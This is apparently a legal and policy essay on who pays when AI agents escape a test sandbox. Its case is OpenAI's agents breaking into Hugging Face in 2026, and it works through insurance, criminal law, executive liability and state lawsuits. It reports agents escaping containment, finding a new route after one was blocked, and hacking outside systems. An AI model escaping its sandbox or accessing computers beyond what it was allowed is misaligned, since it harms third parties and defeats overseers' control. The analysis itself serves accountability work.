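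Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that some insurers have sought approval to exclude any claim resulting from the use of AI from policies that protect directors or cover professional mistakes. It also repeats a remark by an executive at the broker Aon, who said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims caused by a single AI provider's error.

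Insurance is more likely to cover victims than developers. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying that their policies covered attacks involving AI. But some were discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many companies at once, which is the most likely form of a catastrophe.

A developer's own insurance may offer it little protection. The law firm Stewarts explains in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that a cyber policy will not automatically cover a developer for its agents' attacks on other companies, and that cover for professional errors generally requires a wrongful act by the developer. If legislators introduced strict liability without also requiring suitable insurance, careful developers could therefore become liable in the very cases their policies do not cover. An insurer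 that has paid for a victim's damage can also usually sue the developer in the victim's place, so the developer may face a claim even if the victim would not have sued.

Anthropic has acknowledged most of this. In September it warned that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question, according to Kovacs. In its share filing, made public in October, it warned that the exposure from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It added in the summary of risks that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reported. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect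 themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warnings are not forecasts. But they make it hard for Anthropic to argue later that nobody could have foreseen a loss it could not pay for.

### The case against strict liability

Opponents argue that strict liability would stop developers from doing useful work, because a developer would pay for all the harm its models cause but earn only part of the benefit. Suppose a new model would bring its developer $100 million and other people $500 million, but cause $300 million of expected harm. Releasing it would have an expected net benefit of $300 million, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $200 million and so would withhold it. An unaccountable developer has the opposite incentive, to release too much.

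This has happened in other industries. In the 1980s, lawsuits over children's vaccines led several American manufacturers to stop making them, and doctors feared shortages. Congress responded in 1986 by limiting lawsuits against the manufacturers and creating a compensation fund for injured children, financed by a small tax on each dose. The case for protecting manufacturers is unusually strong for vaccines, however, because vaccines protect many people who never pay for them, and most of the people at risk are patients who also benefit. Hugging Face, by contrast, gained nothing from OpenAI's test. Trout reports that scholars are unsure how much strict liability would slow AI innovation. However, the developer arguably should have slowed down in the tests that went wrong in July.

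Compulsory insurance would be hardest on small developers, which might have to pay large premiums before they had any revenue. But exempting them would exempt the companies that liability deters least, because a company with $5 million in the bank has even less to lose from a disaster than one with $100 billion. It would be better to base the duty to insure on what a model can do than on the size of its developer. Most small developers train nothing that could cause a catastrophe, and any that do should have to insure, however little money they have.

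Open-weight models are a harder case, because an insurer might refuse at any price to cover a model that the developer no longer controls. Strict liability would then effectively ban a university group from publishing a capable model. Supporters of strict liability can reply that an insurer would refuse because the risk is unlimited. But if closed models carried the same danger and only their rich developers could buy insurance, the law would give those developers a monopoly. The EU's exemption for non-commercial free software avoids part of this problem, but it does not help the people such software might harm.

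AI developers may want less liability than they have now. According to Tucker, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed a "liability exemption" that he claimed the AI labs were asking for.

Many opponents of strict liability would prefer regulators to set safety rules before anyone is hurt. Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He thought that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and that regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. Developers know far more than any government agency, which is a reason to make them bear the cost of ordinary accidents and let them work out how to prevent those accidents. But they could not pay for a trillion-dollar accident, and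 a court might not be in a position to order them to, which is a reason to regulate that risk in advance.

Compulsory insurance falls between the two, because a developer could not begin a dangerous run until an insurer agreed to cover it. An insurer with $200 billion at stake would want to inspect the sandbox before agreeing. But the insurer would have no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss above the cap, so someone else, most likely a regulator, would need the power to forbid a run whose worst outcome nobody could pay for.

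## Criminal law, public enforcement and the accountability of executives

Damages and insurance cannot fully deter a developer from risking harm that it could never pay for. Criminal law can threaten its executives with prison, and public authorities can ask a court to stop dangerous work before anyone is harmed. As of December 2026, no American prosecutor appeared to have charged anyone over that year's intrusions by AI agents. Florida, California and a nonprofit had filed civil suits against OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and its competitors.

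### The mental element in crime

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have partly copied, defines four guilty states of mind. People act purposely if they want the result, knowingly if they are practically certain of it, recklessly if they consciously ignore a serious and unjustified risk, and negligently if they should have noticed such a risk but did not. An engineer who restarts a hacking test while expecting the agents to escape again is at least reckless, while one who never opened the alerts is probably only negligent.

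The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, generally requires more than recklessness. It makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to intentionally damage a computer by sending it code or commands. A third offence covers reckless damage, but only by someone who accessed the computer intentionally. None of these offences covers a developer that was merely reckless about whether its agents would break into Hugging Face.

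Former government lawyers differ on how much this matters. Tucker quotes Michael Zweiback, who once led a cybercrime section in the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, as saying the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, doubts that prosecutors could attribute an agent's intention to the company that built it. The wording of the hacking law supports Raj, though prosecutors might find another statute to use.

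The agents' own words are not enough to prove a guilty mind. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes one agent that described the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking", which would be damning evidence against a human hacker. If an employee had written it, the company might be guilty too, because American companies are liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and partly for the company's benefit. But an agent is not an employee or a legal person, so the guilty mind has to belong to a human.

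Prosecutors could try to prove the company's state of mind by combining what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and the appeals court allowed the jury to add together the knowledge of different employees. Doing the same for OpenAI's staff as of 7 July would show that the company knew its agents had reached the internet and taken control of an internal server, but not that anyone meant them to enter Hugging Face.

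Courts also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) this applies only if a person believes that a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The on-call staff who looked at the alert on 27 June and advised against stopping the run seem to have misjudged what they saw rather than deliberately avoided finding out.

### United States v. Morris

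Criminal courts have dealt before with a hacking program that its creator lost control of. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) onto the early internet. He wanted to show how poor the security was, and designed the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. It broke into computers by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing passwords.

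Morris designed the worm to check whether a computer already had a copy, so that it would not overload any machine. He realised that an administrator could block the worm by making a computer falsely report that it had a copy, so he programmed the worm to install another copy every seventh time it received that report. He underestimated how often the worm would check, so copies accumulated and machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

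The law at the time punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and so caused damage. Morris had accounts at a few universities, but he wrote the worm to enter machines where he had none. He argued that prosecutors also had to prove he intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, and upheld his conviction. The trial judge had sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

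Morris did not choose the individual machines either, so the fact that a program picked its own targets is no defence. But his program did what he intended, which was to break into strangers' computers. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack software inside a sandbox, told them to use only the intended flaw, and put a barrier between them and the internet. The barrier was inadequate, but building it is evidence that the company did not intend its agents to break into strangers' computers.

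A laboratory could lose this protection if it removed the barrier to see how far its agents would get on the open internet. It would then be in much the same position as Morris. The case is harder if a laboratory discovers its agents inside a stranger's network and lets them continue for another day to collect data. It did not intend the original break-in, but after the discovery someone chose to let the access continue. There is no evidence that this happened in July, when OpenAI did not know where its agents were.

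### Amazon and Perplexity

In the best-known recent dispute over agents and hacking law, the agent did what its user wanted. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser, Comet, whose agent can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Comet had likely entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

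Neither that order nor the appeal ruling of August 2026 decides how hacking law applies to an escaped agent. Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whose permission counts, but both Perplexity and the customer intend the agent to enter Amazon's site. In the July case, nobody claims that Hugging Face gave permission, and it is hard to find a person who intended the agents to go in. The Amazon case is also civil and at a preliminary stage, so the judge had to decide only what Amazon was likely to prove.

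The case may still matter to developers whose agents work on live websites. Once a site's owner has told a company to keep its agents out, the company will find it much harder to claim that their next visit was unintentional.

### What prosecutors have said

Federal officials have shown little interest in prosecuting the developers. According to Tucker, FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the government could not punish someone who built a model lawfully if a criminal then altered it. That is a fair point about open weights, but no criminal altered the model that attacked Hugging Face. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more generally that his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

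Prosecutors would have more options if people died. In 1942 a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed about 490 people, many trapped behind locked or blocked exits. The owner, Barnett Welansky, was in hospital that night and did not want a fire. In *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), Massachusetts' highest court upheld his conviction for involuntary manslaughter because he had been reckless about his customers' safety.

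A developer whose escaped agent killed patients by shutting down a hospital's equipment could face a similar charge if its managers had known of earlier escapes and resumed testing without better barriers. A reckless developer therefore faces greater criminal liability in the United States if its agent kills a patient than if the agent only steals data. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the managers' decision caused the deaths. Warnings the managers had read would count for much more than warnings that never reached them. *The New York Times* has reported, according to The Indian Express, that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about the security of its tests, and prosecutors considering charges would want to know who heard those concerns.

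### Executives who failed to prevent a violation

For some offences, American courts can convict an executive who had the power to prevent a violation and failed to do so, even if the executive did not know about it. This rule is called the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

The doctrine comes from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that repackaged other manufacturers' drugs and shipped some that were mislabelled or below strength. He took no personal part in the shipments. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that customers cannot protect themselves from bad drugs, so a person who stands in "responsible relation to a public danger" should bear the risk instead.

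*United States v. Park* (1975) clarified the test. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 government inspectors told him about rats in the company's Philadelphia warehouse, and the next year they found rodents at its Baltimore warehouse too. When inspectors returned to Baltimore in 1972, conditions had improved but there were still rodents. Park said that he had asked the responsible managers to deal with the problem and could have done nothing more useful himself. He was convicted and fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the Philadelphia warning had shown him that he could not rely on his system of delegation.

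Penalties can be heavier than that. In 2010, eggs from an Iowa company caused a national salmonella outbreak, and two of the company's executives later pleaded guilty to misdemeanours under the same law. An appeals court upheld their three-month prison sentences in 2016, although they had not admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated.

The events of July resemble *Park* in one respect. After the first escape, OpenAI blocked the route its agents had used, and new agents found another almost at once. An executive who knew about the first escape and simply trusted the same managers to prevent the next would have had trouble using Park's defence. Even an executive who did not know about it might have been liable if preventing escapes was part of the job.

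But the *Park* doctrine does not apply to OpenAI's executives, because it only determines who is liable for an offence that already exists. Food and drug law makes it an offence to ship contaminated food, regardless of anyone's state of mind. The hacking law requires intention, so if nobody intended the access, there was no violation for an executive to prevent. An equivalent for AI would need a new offence, such as allowing an agent under test to enter an outside computer without the computer owner's permission.

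Legislators would also have to ensure that someone had the necessary authority. In a large laboratory, one executive may run research, another security and a third the computers, and after an incident each could blame the others. A law could require every developer to name a senior person who can stop any test and receives every report of an escape.

The defence would be the hardest part to draft. Under *Park*, an executive can avoid conviction by showing that preventing the violation was impossible. A developer can always prevent an escape by not running the test. If that counts as prevention, the defence would always fail, and even the most careful executives could be convicted. If it does not, every executive will argue that the agent could not have been stopped. A workable statute would list precautions, such as a sandbox with no route to the internet, an attempt by outsiders to break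 out of it and someone monitoring the test, and would give a defence to an executive who had made sure that all of them were in place.

Under an offence of this kind, unlike one that requires knowledge, executives could not protect themselves by staying uninformed. It would also punish some people who do not deserve it, or who deserve it only slightly. That may be tolerable for a fine of a few hundred dollars, but it is hard to defend for prison. Since 2016, British law has allowed up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail, but only if the manager knew of the risk and behaved far worse than could reasonably be expected. A comparable offence for AI would suit managers who restart a test they know is unsafe.

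For now, an executive at an AI company probably faces a greater risk of prosecution for hiding an intrusion than for causing one. In 2016, hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers while the FTC was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and have them sign an agreement falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation.

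### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Executives can also face civil claims, which can succeed without proof of a guilty mind or proof beyond reasonable doubt. On 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Altman in a state court, mainly over ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims for deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, plus a claim against OpenAI for fraudulent misrepresentation. The state alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, including to children, while hiding serious risks. It seeks damages, an injunction, any profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *florida sues openai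 and sam altman over chatgpt public safety risks* (2026).

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, and that he directed or approved the conduct that harmed people in Florida. The state therefore seeks to hold him liable for decisions it must prove he made, not merely for being chief executive. A similar allegation would be harder to make about the July attack, because the published record does not show what any executive decided about the test.

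On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). It would also stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, misrepresenting its safety or designing it to prolong conversations. In the motion, Uthmeier cites the Hugging Face attack and argues that OpenAI's leaders have themselves asked the government to restrain them.

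That argument is clever but weak. Altman had said that the industry should slow down together, and a company can consistently want rules for everyone while opposing an order that binds only itself. OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company had just paused training its most capable models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Training resumed on 1 October. The pause may have made an emergency order seem less urgent, but its quick end shows why Florida did not want to rely on a voluntary pause.

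The requested remedy also does not match the harm. Most of the June complaint concerns what a finished chatbot tells its users, and a judge could correct that without controlling which models a Californian company trains. OpenAI will probably argue that a county court in Florida should not decide this for the whole country. The request was undecided when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* described it. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a later account of the state's campaign against technology companies, mentions no ruling, and the request appears to have still been pending in December.

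Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation, which Uthmeier opened in April over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. He alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman. OpenAI, quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, denies that its product was responsible for the crime. In September, according to WLRN, Uthmeier called for a new law imposing criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, which suggests he may consider existing law insufficient.

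### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, gave his first interview after the attack on 31 July. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, quotes him as saying that "this cyberattack is a crime". He nevertheless ruled out a lawsuit. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) reports him as saying that a company of about 200 people has neither the resources nor the wish to fight a long lawsuit against the largest AI developers, and that he thought cooperation mattered more.

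Instead of suing OpenAI, Hugging Face's CEO, Delangue, asked it for $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build better defences. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) adds that he wanted OpenAI to release complete records of the agents' activity. Delangue described the talks as good, but there is no public confirmation that OpenAI agreed to the $100 million.

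This was probably a sensible choice for Hugging Face. It might not have recovered most of its costs under negligence law, and it would certainly have had legal fees to pay. Federal hacking law lets victims claim some losses from an intruder, including the cost of investigating the intrusion. But the claim, like the crime, requires intentional access, and the Act expressly rules out claims for negligent software design. By September the company had also agreed to a takeover by Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and had little reason to want a dispute with one of the largest.

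The public's interest was different, because a private settlement would have set no precedent and given nothing to the other organisations that OpenAI's agents had entered. Delangue wanted the law to hold companies responsible so that such attacks did not become normal, but his company was not going to bring a test case.

### The nonprofit's suit

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided it was important that "somebody do it" after Hugging Face declined and the Nvidia deal became public. The suit asks for no damages, but seeks an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents.

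*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" someone else's access. The "causes" wording fits a developer whose agents did the hacking. LASST also cites California's ban on the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

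Even without that defence, LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the company did not know about the attack until it was over. LASST might argue that OpenAI knew in early July that its agents were likely to get out, and that it did enough to cause what they did next. A court that accepted this would be treating knowledge of a risk as knowledge of the access, which is a large step in a law that also defines crimes.

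LASST must also show that it is entitled to sue, since it was not the one hacked. The hacking law gives a claim to the owner of the computer, so LASST uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices but requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST claims to have diverted dozens of hours of staff time to briefing regulators and the public. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) supports this argument. In that case, the state's supreme court held that an organisation could sue after spending staff time on countering a practice that threatened its mission, provided that the time was not spent on the lawsuit.

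OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling had been reported as of December. Even if LASST wins, an order against "knowingly" accessing other people's systems may change little, because OpenAI did not know about the agents' access in July.

### California's suit

A state can avoid some of these difficulties because it does not need a victim's cooperation or an injury of its own, and it can demand documents before it sues. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first brought by a state specifically over the cyberattacks.

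The complaint alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without authorisation and that it made misleading statements about how safely it tests its models. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the attorney general's office says OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. To prove the allegation about misleading statements, the state has to show what OpenAI told the public and that it was likely to mislead them, regardless of what the agents intended or whether anyone foresaw the attack.

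The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine covering conduct, such as blocking a road or polluting a river, that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public. In California, the interference must affect a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarises the state's argument that the harm unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. This balancing resembles the Hand formula in negligence, but a nuisance claim concerns a continuing danger to many people, and the usual remedy is an order to end it.

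Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes decades earlier while knowing that it was poisonous, and the companies eventually paid $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI could argue that its agents entered particular companies' computers, and that several private wrongs do not add up to interference with a public right. California would answer that every other computer on the internet is also at risk.

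Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 incidents. IBTimes UK explains that these were cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number supports the claim that OpenAI had a continuing problem, but nobody can tell how serious it was without knowing how many of the agents reached outsiders. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions and has replied to subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

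California wants court orders to make testing safer, the return of money or profits gained through unfair practices, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If every incident were one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI spends each day reviewing its agents' past activity. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022 Johnson & Johnson had to pay California $302 million over misleading marketing of surgical mesh because the judge had counted the company's hundreds of thousands of misleading communications. The claim about OpenAI's public statements may therefore carry far larger penalties than the claim about the intrusions, although a court order on testing would affect the company more than either.

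OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit seemed to single out his company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to the company's technical reports and stronger safeguards in a reply quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The objection to being singled out is a poor legal defence, since other companies' violations would not excuse OpenAI's. It may also be premature, because Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

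The reply is more convincing as a complaint about policy. OpenAI supplied the figure of 80 itself, and other developers will notice that it appeared in a lawsuit. If California pursues only the company that reports the most, the rest will learn to count less carefully. The state can reduce this problem by pressing Anthropic, Google and Meta for the same information and giving OpenAI credit for what it volunteered. An order against one developer would also leave its competitors free to run the same tests.

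California says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), while OpenAI has called it a "warning shot" for the world. Neither description shows what OpenAI's staff should have expected on 7 July. No court has ruled on any of the allegations, and the case was still at its earliest stage in December.

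### The FTC and the other states

Bot Mutiny reports that the FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. As of December, the FTC had announced no charges or settlement. The agency can act against practices that are deceptive, or that are unfair because they cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court confirmed that a hotel chain's poor computer security could be an unfair practice.

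Wyndham had failed to protect its own customers' data. OpenAI's agents read little customer data at Hugging Face, so the FTC may find it easier to argue that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of these general rules. Most successful investigations of this kind end in a settlement that requires many years of outside inspections, and the FTC can seek fines if the company breaks the settlement. Regular inspection of a developer's sandboxes might be more useful than a modest fine.

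Other state attorneys general have applied pressure without suing over the intrusion. A coalition that includes the Iowa Attorney General demanded an explanation from OpenAI, asserting that the company's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe poses an imminent risk to their states. Such a demand takes the states little effort and can bring out facts that a victim could not obtain. But most of these officials are elected and can benefit politically from opposing a famous AI company, so their boldest public claims may not be the ones with the strongest legal basis.

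Public enforcement also does little for victims. Penalties go to the government, and an injunction does not pay for rebuilding servers. Hugging Face would probably receive nothing directly from California's penalties, though anything the state proves could help a later claimant.

### The White House accord and Congress

On the day LASST sued, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

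A court might order several of these measures. An auditor who had seen the June alerts might have questioned the decision to resume testing, and a board committee would make it harder for directors to say that nobody told them. The accord also covers OpenAI's main competitors, unlike California's suit. But a company that breaks it faces no penalty, and neither victims nor states can enforce it. State consumer law could still give its promises some force, because a signatory that publicly claims to follow the accord but does not might be liable for deceiving the public.

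Some bills in Congress would give developers new legal duties. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue their developers. It mainly targets products like chatbots, so it might not help someone harmed by an unreleased model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deployment, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025 to shield developers from some claims if they published technical information about their models. None of these bills appears to have become law.

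Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, has also opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. At a hearing on 30 September, he said that Congress might need to clarify that AI agents are liable for consumer harm, as people and companies are. The Indian Express quoted him as adding that "we don’t have to invent an entirely new system" because American law had long dealt with other products. This suggests that he wants the companies to pay, although his first remark, taken literally, would leave victims with a claim against software that owns nothing.

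The same article names three people with very different interests who have endorsed the idea that AI companies are liable for what their systems do: Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Joe Biden; David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser; and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. They agree less than their shared endorsement suggests, because people who oppose new regulation can endorse liability under existing law as an alternative to it. Nvidia would also rarely be the defendant, since it mostly sells the chips that other companies use to train their models.

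Khan argues that law enforcers can already charge companies "and their CEOs" for releasing dangerous or defective products, and that there is "no AI exemption" from existing law. During her time at the FTC, the agency held a chief executive to account without a criminal trial. After hackers stole data on about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, the FTC accused its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, of failing to put proper security in place despite an earlier warning. The settlement, which became final in 2023, requires him to set up a security programme at any future company he runs that collects data on more than 25,000 people. A similar order against an AI executive would apply at the executive's next laboratory as well as the current one, and the FTC would not have to prove that anyone intended an attack.
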